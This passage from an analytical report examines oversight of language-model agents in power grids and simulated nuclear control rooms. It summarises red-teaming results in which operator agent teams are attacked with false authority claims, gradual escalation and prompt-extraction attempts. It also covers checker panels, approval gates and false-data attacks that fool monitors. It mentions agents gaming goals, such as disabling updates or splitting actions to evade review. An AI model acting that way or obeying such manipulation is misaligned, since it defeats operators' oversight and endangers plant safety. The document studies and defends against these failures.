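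| 4 and 5: business networks | Agents and language models that improve business processes; joint analysis of plant and office data, for example to detect threats |

The feeder and fleet agents in the solar example do work that belongs at the lower levels, where the table lists neither agents nor language models. The agencies accept that a small predictive model may help keep a process safe, so they object only to particular kinds of AI.

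The agencies' guidance is voluntary. Its firmest statement, in a list of risks under reliability, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Its advice on oversight and failsafes is milder. The agencies want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions, and they urge caution with AI that directly influences control. Where AI changes control logic, they ask for points at which a person can step in, based for instance on a safety threshold or another sensor. They also tell owners to "limit", rather than forbid, active control by AI without a human in the loop.

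The agencies therefore come close to ruling language models out of safety decisions, while leaving some room for AI in control. On the solar feeder, safety decisions are hard to separate from other decisions. Raising exports by 400 kilowatts is a commercial decision when the highest voltage is 1.010 but a safety decision when it is 1.040, and the factory shutdown described earlier could move the feeder from one condition to the other within minutes. A utility could not sort its agents' tasks into safe and unsafe ones just once.

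### Five kinds of risk from agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners turned to agents in particular in May 2026. They describe five kinds of risk:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is insecure from the start, for example because it checks a permission once at start-up and relies on that answer from then on.
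- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** the connections between agents and tools let one fault spread through the whole system.
- **Accountability:** so many agents contribute to an outcome that nobody can establish which of them, or which design choice, caused it.

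Narrower permissions would reduce the first of these risks and limit the damage from some of the others, but they would not stop an agent from misunderstanding its goal. The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

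The agencies wrote this advice for ordinary IT environments, and they refer readers to the 2025 guidance for operational technology. But it would be odd to accept a risk in a substation that they consider too high for an office. They also report that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. If so, some organisations already use agents for riskier work than the agencies advise.

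### Delegation and approval in the agencies' advice

For agents that organisations do deploy, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents not change their own privileges, and that each delegation have an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. The agencies also suggest separate roles, which they call orchestrator, reader and actuator. On the feeder, one agent would plan the release, another would read the voltages and a third would set the export limits, so no agent would act on readings it had supplied itself.

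Several agents would have to agree on an action of moderate consequence, and a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agents, decide which actions need that approval. The agencies suggest classifying actions by their likely impact, their chance of going wrong and how easy they are to reverse.

The same document recommends trust scores, narrow credentials and a second agent to check new tasks. In its advice, human approval is evidently one layer among several, so it only partly supports relying on people alone.

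The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain situations, but this advice is poorly suited to a plant. In an office, stopping usually causes only a delay, while on the feeder it could be one of the harmful failures to act described earlier.

### Zero trust in plants that cannot stop

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026) addresses this difficulty. The US agency CISA wrote the guide with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust security assumes that an intruder has already got in. The system checks each request by identity, context and risk, and doesn't trust anyone just because they are inside the network.

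The group considers it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the office version of this approach wholesale to operational technology. Most of these networks run without authentication or encryption, much of the equipment is decades old, and operators often share accounts. The group calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts that staff can use in an emergency. Staff must also get temporary access promptly, because those who have to wait may find unofficial ways around the rules.

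These recommendations mostly concern staff, vendors and intruders, but they also apply to human approval of agents. If the approval software fails during a storm, the operator still needs another way to change the export limits, such as an emergency account. Agents must not have access to that account, or an agent whose request is refused could try to make the change through it.

CISA and its co-authors also recommend separating control systems from safety systems, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot disable the other. They suggest that shutting a plant down can be the right response to a compromise of the safety network, since the loss would then be financial. Separating the systems is probably the most practical way to keep language-model agents out of safety decisions. An agent could adjust export limits but could not reach the relay that disconnects a plant at a dangerous voltage.

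The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 8 October with a guide mainly for defence and national security systems. In it, NSA acknowledges that old and specialised equipment may not support the controls common in office systems, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* reports that the guide covers 84 activities, including 26 high-impact steps that organisations can take now. NSA also warns that adding AI to operational technology creates new attack surfaces and opportunities for disruption, according to ExecutiveGov. Eight days later, US agencies published practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents, with examples that include an agent manipulating physical actuators without authorisation, according to National Law Review's *When the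 AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates safety uses of AI without banning them. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

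These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, which include critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, they start on 2 August 2028.

The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. A model that judges whether the feeder's voltage is safe would probably qualify. A fleet agent whose stated purpose is to waste less solar power is a less certain case, even though its mistakes could cause an overvoltage.

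### How much a person can check

Both the American and the European approach assume that people can review what an AI system proposes. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. These are judgements by experienced agencies, which did not measure the effects.

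Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Some also followed a wrong recommendation from the aid even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Professional dispatchers might do better than students, and a simple aid differs from an agent that explains its recommendations in fluent prose. But an explanation could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive as well as easier to check.

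There is little direct evidence from control rooms that use language-model agents, and the Greek experiment described earlier used a test program in place of a human approver.

CISA and its partners advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checker flags 90% of dangerous proposals and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would flag on average about 50 safe ones and 0.9 dangerous ones, or about 55 false alarms for each real one. An operator who learned to dismiss the checker's warnings would be right about 98% of the time.

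The number of agents one person can oversee depends on similar quantities:

agents per person ≤ minutes available per hour / (requests per agent per hour × minutes per review).

An operator with 30 minutes an hour for reviews could oversee three agents if each agent sends five requests an hour and each review takes two minutes. At 20 seconds per review, the operator could nominally oversee 18, but that may be only enough time to read the agent's summary and press a button. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive evenly, which they would not do in a storm.

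### When advice becomes control

Critics of this view can object that advice nobody has time to check becomes control in practice. Suppose the planning agent on the feeder may only recommend releases. The operator has approved the last 300, all of them sound, and approves the next one after a glance. The export limits then change, in effect, on the language model's recommendation alone, although the operator formally made the decision and is answerable for it.

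Even a careful operator depends on what the screen shows. If it shows only the agent's own summary, the operator can't tell by rereading it that the highest voltage is 1.044 and not 1.030. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate voltage readings, temperature sensors or their own senses. These checks make the review much more useful but take longer, so the operator can oversee fewer agents.

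The agencies list maintaining operators' skills among the benefits of keeping people in the loop, but they also warn that reliance on AI erodes those skills. Both can be true, because operators who approve releases get practice at the voltage calculation only if they work through it first rather than just pressing a button.

Supporters could respond by keeping agents away from live recommendations altogether. That would be consistent, and on the feeder the only loss might be some solar power, because fixed controllers already hold the voltage within limits. The loss would be greater in a complicated emergency, where an agent might find a way to restore supply that a tired dispatcher would overlook. Nobody has yet measured that benefit in a real control room, so the agencies' caution is reasonable for now.

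### Approval for a few actions

A less drastic answer is to keep human approval only for the few actions that matter most. Suppose the agents on a group of feeders make 600 proposals a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take an operator 20 hours. If only six are consequential, such as energising a line after repairs, the operator could spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour. A physics check and narrow permissions would have to cover the other 594.

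The arrangement depends on how the utility selects the six. An agent could split a 400-kilowatt release into eight 50-kilowatt releases, each too small to need approval, without intending to avoid review. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change over a period. Software outside the agents should also determine each request's category from the command itself, because an agent that describes its own request as routine has in effect decided that no person needs to see it.

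Consequential actions also tend to happen close together. If a storm produces 60 of them in two hours and each takes ten minutes to review, the utility needs five reviewers. The utility could have staff approve certain responses in advance. For example, a rule could always allow exports to fall when the voltage is too high but require approval for them to rise. Such a rule needs care, since cutting solar output could leave a section of the network short of power if the storm has disconnected it from the main grid.

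Finally, an approval can go out of date, as a credential can, so a gate should repeat the voltage check at the moment of release. Each approval should also cover only one exact command, because agents in simulated operator teams have been led to misuse approvals that people had given for something else.

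## Whether an AI operator team keeps to its chain of command under attack

Nuclear control rooms have a strict chain of command, with written limits on what each operator may do and who must approve it. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the jobs in a simulated control room to language-model agents and then attacks the team with misleading messages. The experiment combines several defences discussed so far: ranked authority, a supervising advisor, fixed rules outside the agents and an approval step. It also measures harm by the state of the plant, whereas most tests of this kind have another language model judge what the agents wrote.

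### Five operators and six safety functions

The team has five members:

- The senior reactor operator has final command.
- The reactor operator runs the reactor side of the plant.
- The turbine operator runs the steam and turbine side.
- The auxiliary field operator carries out low-impact work around the plant.
- The safety technical advisor reviews the others' decisions independently.

In each run, all five agents used the same language model. The plant was a fairly simple text-based simulator with 14 measurements, such as coolant pressure, and 11 subsystems. At every time step, the simulator recalculated six critical safety functions, which are conditions a plant must maintain to count as safe. They cover control of the nuclear reaction, core cooling, heat removal from the plant, the coolant circuit, the containment building and radioactivity. If the plant lost any of them, the attack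 succeeded and the run ended.

Fixed rules outside the agents assign every action an authority class, from L1 for reading instruments to L5 for overriding the advisor's veto. The class depends on the type of action, the equipment and the condition of the plant. For instance, a minor adjustment to a safety system is L2 in normal operation, L3 when something is wrong and L4 in an emergency. Nobody may authorise certain actions, such as disabling a safety system. Since the agents can't choose the class, an attacker gains nothing by persuading one of them to describe a major action as routine.

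Low-impact actions take effect immediately, while the others need approval from a "mock human", a set of rules that stands in for a person. The results therefore provide little evidence about real human approval, as with the test program in the Greek experiment.

The attacker could pose as an outsider or a member of staff, or send messages through a compromised supplier or a compromised auxiliary agent that the operators consult. Each session allowed up to ten messages, and after each one the attacker received a short, censored summary of its effect. The attacker could not send messages on the five operators' internal channel.

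The headline results count lost safety functions, which are a clear sign of harm but only an indirect sign that the chain of command has failed. If a false report convinces the senior operator to order a harmful change and the mock human approves it, the plant becomes unsafe because information trust failed, even though everyone stayed within their authority. The results include that case, but they omit cases where an agent exceeds its authority without doing enough damage to lose a safety function.

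### Two sets of results

Lee and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight configurations. The plant started either at normal full power or with a small coolant leak, the team had either none or all of the researchers' ten extra safeguards, and the advisor was either absent or present. The safeguards included a check on the sender's signature, a second-person check for major actions and a requirement to cite a written procedure. Each model ran 72 sessions per configuration, and 574 sessions per model were valid.

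In a second experiment, they took 149 recorded sessions and sent the same messages, unchanged and in the same order, to four models.

| | Full grid | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per model | 574 | 149 |
| Attacker's messages | New for each model, adapted to the feedback | Recorded earlier, the same for every model |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | Not tested | 12.1% |
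| Qwen3.5 (35B) | Not tested | 11.4% |

Claude did 14 points worse than GPT in the full grid but slightly better in the replay, where Claude lost a safety function in 13 sessions and GPT in 17. The small difference in the replay may be chance. The disappearance of the 14-point gap is harder to attribute to chance and has several plausible causes.

The most obvious difference is that the attacker could no longer adapt in the replay. In the full grid, it could notice which approach was working on Claude and continue with it. A recorded message stays the same even when the team has responded differently from the team in the original session. Some recordings also came from attacks on one model, which the paper does not name, and that model would tend to look weaker in the replay.

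The selection of sessions matters too. The researchers kept only recordings with at least three attacker messages, which must have removed many of the quickest successes, because they report that almost all successful attacks succeed within the first three messages. They also left out every session from the configuration in which GPT had its largest advantage. That omission can explain only part of the change, because the full-grid averages without that configuration would still be about 27% for GPT and 37% for Claude.

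The full grid better indicates how a team might fare against a determined attacker, who would adapt, while the replay is more useful for comparing models on identical messages. The paper's abstract gives only the replay's range, 8.7% to 12.1%, which could give readers too favourable an impression.

Neither set includes a rate for runs without an attacker. This matters most in the leak scenario, where the plant deteriorates unless the operators respond correctly, so the team might have lost some of those runs even without an attacker.

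False claims of authority were the most effective attack in the full grid, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT and 54.2% against Claude. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* also found claimed authority to be the most effective kind of pressure in its tests on office rules. Gradual escalation came next in the full grid, at 29.2% against GPT and 50.3% against Claude. It builds confidence before making the harmful request, and vulnerability to this tactic is also the main weakness of trust scores. Attempts to extract hidden instructions led to a loss in only about 10% of sessions.

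The results also show that fixed rules can block a forbidden action without preventing harm. In some sessions, the attacker tried to make the team silence an alarm that nobody may silence. The rules blocked that action, but 17.2% of these sessions against GPT and 42.2% against Claude still ended with the loss of a safety function. The harm must have had another cause, perhaps a different action or, during the leak, a failure to act.

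### What the advisor changed

With the plant at normal power and all ten safeguards on, adding the advisor cut GPT's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues report that, in the logs, the advisor built on Claude approved many requests backed by false authority that the one built on GPT opposed.

This was one configuration, which they ran with one random seed, and the other three give a different picture.

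| Starting state and safeguards | GPT: without advisor → with advisor | Claude: without advisor → with advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal power, no safeguards | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal power, all ten | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Coolant leak, no safeguards | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, all ten | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

Claude's team did better with the advisor in three of the four configurations, and GPT's team did better in two. On average across the four, the advisor lowered the success rate by about three percentage points for each model. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that an advisor protects GPT teams and endangers Claude teams.

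The individual changes also differ in how much weight they can bear. Claude's rise from 33.3% to 43.1% is a difference of seven sessions out of 72, which chance could easily produce. GPT's fall from 15 successful attacks to one is much harder to attribute to chance. However, the attacker wrote new messages for each model in the full grid, so part of the contrast between the models may come from the attacks. (The paper calls the attacks in this configuration identical, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the method.)

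The ten safeguards also had mixed effects. Across the grid, they lowered GPT's average rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude's rose slightly from 36.4% to 38.5%. The researchers suggest that the safeguards work only when agents write their requests in a recognisable format, and that Claude more often wrote harmful requests as ordinary prose. If so, a utility could close part of the gap by having its equipment accept only formatted commands that have passed the checks. An agent could still use prose to mislead a colleague into sending a correctly formatted command.

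### How far the models' failures overlap

In the replay, 50 of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues call the failures "nearly disjoint" and argue that a panel of different models could make a plant safer, since an attack that fools one would seldom fool the rest.

The counts do not support such a strong description. The four models failed in 17, 13, 18 and 17 sessions, which makes 65 failures in all. If the failures had been completely disjoint, 65 different sessions would have defeated a model. If they had overlapped as much as possible, the number would have been 18. Between these extremes lies independence, where one model's failure in a session says nothing about whether another will fail in it. The expected number of sessions that defeat at least one model is then

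149 × (1 − 132/149 × 136/149 × 131/149 × 132/149) ≈ 55,

where each fraction is the share of sessions that a model survived. The expected number that defeat all four is

149 × 17/149 × 13/149 × 18/149 × 17/149 ≈ 0.02.

| Models defeated in the same session | Sessions expected if failures are independent | Sessions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 |
| One | 46 | 37 |
| Two | 8 | 11 |
| Three | 1 | 2 |
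| Four | 0.02 | 0 |

The overlap is therefore no smaller than chance would produce, and if anything slightly larger. Two or three models failed in 13 sessions, compared with about nine expected if failures were independent, but these numbers are too small to show whether the difference is real. The zero in the last row is unsurprising, because four models that each fail about one time in nine will rarely all fail in the same session unless their failures share a cause.

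Finding no such session in 149 also does not show that a panel would be very safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. If failures were independent, the rate would be near one in 7,000. The difference would matter a great deal to a plant's operator, and measuring it would take thousands of sessions. The recorded messages were also not designed to fool several models at once, which an attacker who knew about the panel might try to do.

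### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers have relied on independence before, in N-version programming, where separate programmers write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong together. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

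Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those from a carefully checked reference program.

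Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently, and in two cases eight failed at once. Students who had never met sometimes made the same programming mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

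Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. The main lesson for a panel of models is that developing them separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, because some cases are hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson also needed a million tests to measure the overlap in failures well, whereas the replay had 149 sessions.

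The idea has become attractive again because language models make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. But language models also share mistakes. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. A utility that picked the four best models for its panel might therefore get less protection than it would expect from their individual scores.

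A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting by majority answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often. Legal questions are very different from reactor control, but this result favours a panel in which a single objection can stop an action.

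### The price of a unanimous panel

In a unanimous panel, an action goes ahead only if every model approves it. Lee and colleagues calculate that such a panel would have blocked all 50 successful attacks in the replay, though they describe this as an upper bound. They compared whole sessions and did not have the four models vote on the same action, so a team that survived a session may never have faced the decision that another team got wrong.

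They also did not measure how many safe actions the panel would refuse. If each of *n* members wrongly refuses a share *r* of safe actions, and their mistakes are independent, the panel refuses

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) gives some idea of *r*. It had 15 language models approve or refuse agents' requests. When the models saw a trusted display of what each action would do, they wrongly refused 16% of the harmless requests, with individual models ranging from 0% to 39%. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which had a placeholder where the requested file should have been. Excluding the refusals caused by this flaw, the rate was about 2%.

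If each member wrongly refuses 2% of safe actions, a panel of four would refuse about 8% of them. On the feeders that generate 600 proposals a day, someone would have to sort out nearly 50 wrong refusals daily. If each member's rate were 16%, the panel would refuse about half of all safe actions. The panel would wrongly refuse less often if the models tended to refuse the same requests, but models with such similar judgement are also more likely to approve the same attack.

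Better information may help a team more than extra members. The 15 models caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's own description of an action, compared with 98% when they saw the trusted display. Four independent checkers that each catch 30% would together catch about 76%, so one checker with the display would still catch more.

Requiring unanimity also creates a new danger, because any one member can block an action the plant needs. During a coolant leak, the team may have to inject water into the reactor. An attacker who wants to prevent this has to mislead only one of the four models. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being misled, the attacker will succeed about 34% of the time.

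A plant could reduce this danger by making the rule depend on the action. For example, it might require all members to agree before a safety system is switched off, but let any one member start it. This suits equipment that is safe to start unnecessarily, but some equipment is not. The plant would have to define which actions count as protective through fixed rules, like those that set the authority classes.

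### Teams the experiment left out

In the sessions that Lee and colleagues ran, the advisor could only comment. The simulator also has two modes that give the advisor a veto, one in which the senior operator can override it and one in which nobody can, but they tested neither. A veto would have helped against requests that the advisor opposed and the others carried out anyway, but not against the false claims of authority that the Claude-based advisor approved.

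A proper test of a veto would change nothing else. In this experiment the advisor was also a fifth agent with its own messages, so the effect of its authority is hard to isolate. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the existing evidence on hierarchy as contradictory and uses a cleaner design. It varies only a manager agent's power to send work back, and keeps the roles, instructions, tools, models and data the same. It studies the quality of ordinary work, but the same design would suit a test of a control room under attack.

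A compromised senior operator is perhaps the most serious omission, because that agent has final command. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who introduced faults into a team solving mathematics problems. When they rewrote agents' instructions to cause errors, the team scored 16.0 with only the solver faulty, 14.0 with the solver and critic faulty, and 2.0 with the solver and planner faulty. When they altered agents' messages instead, the team scored 14.0 with the solver and critic faulty and 12.0 with the solver and planner faulty. The models are old and the task is different, but the planner was the more damaging second fault both times. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* found that lower-status agents were more willing to comply with unsafe requests, which could make a compromised senior operator more dangerous in a team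 with a strict hierarchy.

The experiment also never mixed models within a team. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, did so with three agents that answered hard mathematics questions, read one another's answers and then revised their own. Two of the agents always used Llama 3.1 (70B), and the honest agents' final accuracy depended heavily on the third:

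| Third agent | Final accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| Another honest Llama | 42% |
| An honest agent using a different model | 71% |
| A hostile agent using that different model | 22% |

The different model also protected a team that already had a hostile member. With one hostile Llama among the three, the honest agents abandoned a correct answer on 31% of the questions they had all initially answered correctly. Replacing one of the two honest Llamas with the different model cut this to 6%. The different model may have helped partly because it was better at mathematics, not only because it was different.

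Whether to add an outside model thus depends on how likely it is to be hostile. An honest one raises final accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, so adding one improves accuracy on average if the chance that it is hostile is below 29 / (29 + 20), or about 59%. Nilayam and colleagues use a different measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which gives a break-even chance of about 98%. That measure seems too generous, since it barely reflects the damage done by the hostile agent, which cut accuracy by almost half. A plant would need a far lower chance than either figure, because an average over mathematics questions counts all errors equally, while some errors in running a reactor are much worse than others.

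Finally, the four models in the replay were small or mid-sized. Stronger ones might do better, but not necessarily. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models as supervisors of assistant agents. When all six faced the same attacker, GPT-5.6-Sol let a dishonest subordinate take part in work outside its role more often than the other five did. Those were office and consumer tasks, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the strongest models in a simulated plant.

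A new US government testbed could help fill these gaps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which the department's cybersecurity office developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management, which the department introduced in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

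Stormbreaker supports two kinds of test. In "configuration transfer", researchers change one or more parts of a system, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. For example, they could give an advisor a veto, or run it on a different model from the rest of the team, while keeping everything else constant. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, which would be more useful to a utility than a single success rate. The announcement invites utilities to take part but includes no results.

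Stormbreaker could also vary the measurements. The attackers in the nuclear experiment could lie to the operators but could not alter the state of the plant, so the team always had genuine readings to check a false claim against. Xia points out that neither this experiment nor the other published tests of agents in power systems corrupted the data that both an agent and its gate rely on.

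## Whether a check still protects when its data are false

On the solar feeder, the feeder agent estimated the highest voltage at 1.030 when it was really 1.044, so it went ahead with a release that took the feeder over its limit. A physics gate could have stopped the release only if it had a more accurate estimate. In most designs, the gate uses the same estimate as the agent, based on the same meters and network records, so both would predict 1.045 after the release and approve it.

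This is a shared-evidence failure, a wrong approval caused by the checker relying on the same false data as the agent it checks. It can happen even if the gate's program has no faults and nobody has tampered with it. Two people who read the same stopped clock will agree on the time, but their agreement is no evidence that the time is right. Using a different model as the checker would not help if it had only the same data.

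### Why standard error tests can miss false data

Utilities already test their measurements for errors. Few points on a typical feeder have live meters, so the operator's software fills the gaps by state estimation. It finds the voltages that best fit all the available readings and forecasts, with more weight on those assumed to be more accurate. The difference between a reading and its fitted value is called a residual. A broken meter usually leaves a large residual because other readings contradict it. One standard test checks whether any single residual is too large, and another checks their total.

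Both tests measure how far the readings disagree with one another, not how far they are from the truth. If several false readings are together consistent with a possible state of the network, the software settles on that state and the residuals stay small. Xia cites 2009 research that had already described this weakness in power grids.

Feeders are particularly vulnerable to false data because they have few redundant readings. A solar plant's own report is often almost the only evidence of what that plant is producing. When a plant in Xia's simulated feeder misreported its output, the estimate typically shifted so far towards the false reading that only about 1% of the error remained as a residual on that reading.

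### An ordinary gate under false data

Xia's November 2026 preprint tested how false data affect a gate. Xia built two models of one feeder with 26 solar plants. The first represented the real grid and held the true voltages. The second was the operator's digital twin, which relied only on network records, forecasts and imperfect readings. The gates used the twin to make decisions, and a separate evaluator judged those decisions against the true voltages. Rafy's main test of TwinGridShield had used one model both to make decisions and to judge them.

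Each of the 1,654 cases was a request to raise the export limits of two to five plants. Xia chose requests that would bring the highest voltage close to the upper limit of 1.050. A safe request would take it to between 1.040 and 1.0495, and an unsafe one to between 1.0505 and 1.065. In the main attack, the attacker controlled all the data that reached the operator through the solar manufacturers' cloud services, but not the data from the utility's own sensors or its customers' smart meters.

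The ordinary gate calculated the voltages after each release and also ran both standard error tests. With genuine data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones, but with false data it approved 95% of unsafe requests. The error tests gave almost no warning. The total that one of them monitors typically rose by 0.9, but an alarm required a rise of about 30.

The 95% is based on the 147 unsafe requests in the main attack, since the other cases tested honest data, a weaker attacker or wrong records. That sample is still large enough to estimate the true rate for these conditions at between about 90% and 97%. Against the weaker attacker, who controlled only the plants of the company making the request, the ordinary gate approved 39%. Honest readings from the other plants contradicted the false ones, so the error tests still had some value.

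Making the limit stricter worked poorly. When Xia made the gate refuse anything predicted to come within 0.5% of the limit, it still approved 71% of unsafe requests, because an attacker who knows the margin can aim for a prediction that just passes. It also refused 51% of safe requests. A 1% margin cut unsafe approvals to 22% but refused every safe request in the test.

### Checking the claim against an independent meter

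Xia's improved gate obtains evidence that the attacker cannot alter. It works in four steps:

1. The ordinary gate checks the request, and the process stops if it refuses.
2. The improved gate picks the four points where it expects the release to raise the voltage most, and reads the smart meters there.
3. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and refuses the request if any total exceeds 1.050.
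4. It tries out a quarter or half of the release, and refuses the request if the voltages do not respond as predicted.

The third step is the anchored check. It approves a request only if, at every chosen point,

independent reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.050.

Suppose false data have lowered the estimate at one point to 1.035, while a smart meter there reads 1.043. The release will add 0.010. The ordinary gate uses the estimate, calculates 1.035 + 0.010 = 1.045, and approves. The anchored check uses the meter reading instead, so the false estimate does not affect it. It calculates 1.043 + 0.010 = 1.053 and refuses.

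The table compares the gates under the main attack. The last column shows how many safe requests each gate refused when all the data were true.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with error tests | 95% | 3% |
| Anchored check using fresh readings from the solar plants | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters, used only to look for a mismatch with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
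| Anchored check using smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Anchored check using smart meters, plus the trial release | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the solar plants again achieved little because the attacker could send the same false values again. Checking for mismatches was also weak, because the attacker needed to falsify the voltage at only a few points, by amounts that could pass for ordinary meter error. When the gate chose meters at the points with the highest estimated voltage, false data could steer it away from the real trouble spot, and the anchored check's unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

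The anchored check refused 22% of safe requests, mostly because smart meters are imprecise. Xia assumed a typical fixed error of 0.3%, so a request that would reach 1.049 can look as if it will reach 1.052. The check refused 56% of the safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those that ended 0.75% to 1% below it. A utility would therefore see far fewer refusals on days when voltages are moderate. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% also cut the check's refusals from 36% to 9% and its unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4%.

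Each added meter is another chance for an error to block a safe request. Going from one meter to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests that the improved gate approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests it refused from 11% to 37%. Reading smart meters on demand also takes minutes, so the method suits a planned release much better than an emergency.

### Why the same readings helped the estimator less

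Xia compared the anchored check with a seemingly simpler method, which feeds the four smart-meter readings into the state estimation and lets the ordinary gate use the improved estimate. Xia first set both methods to refuse about 10% of safe requests on a set of practice cases. On new cases under the main attack, the anchored check approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, while the gate with the improved estimate approved 31.9%.

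The difference arises because an estimator's result is a compromise among all its readings. The four genuine readings were far outnumbered by false ones that the software treated as about equally accurate, so they typically removed only 16% of the error. In the example above, false data had lowered the estimate by 0.008. Removing 16% of that error raises the estimate by about 0.001, to 1.036. The predicted result is then 1.046, so the gate still approves.

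When Xia set the estimator to give the solar plants' data very little weight, it approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, nearly as few as the anchored check. But a utility can do this only if it knows in advance which source to distrust. Against the weaker attacker, this version's approval rate for unsafe requests was about eight percentage points lower than the anchored check's, because the estimator still had many unfalsified readings to use. The anchored check is therefore most useful when a whole class of data may be false at once.

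### Attacks fitted to the improved gate

The 3.1% figure applies to an attacker trying to fool the ordinary gate. Xia next assumed an attacker who knew the improved gate's rules and which meters it would read, but not what the readings would be. Under this assumption, the first version of the improved gate approved 87% of 143 new unsafe requests.

The twin calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar plants' own reports, so false reports could make a large release look small. Xia fixed this weakness by calculating the rise from the export limits the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. The repaired gate approved 20% of the unsafe requests, compared with 11% of the same requests when the attack was aimed at the ordinary gate. The gate that used the meter readings in its estimate approved 78% under attacks designed for it, or 36% if it gave the solar data little weight.

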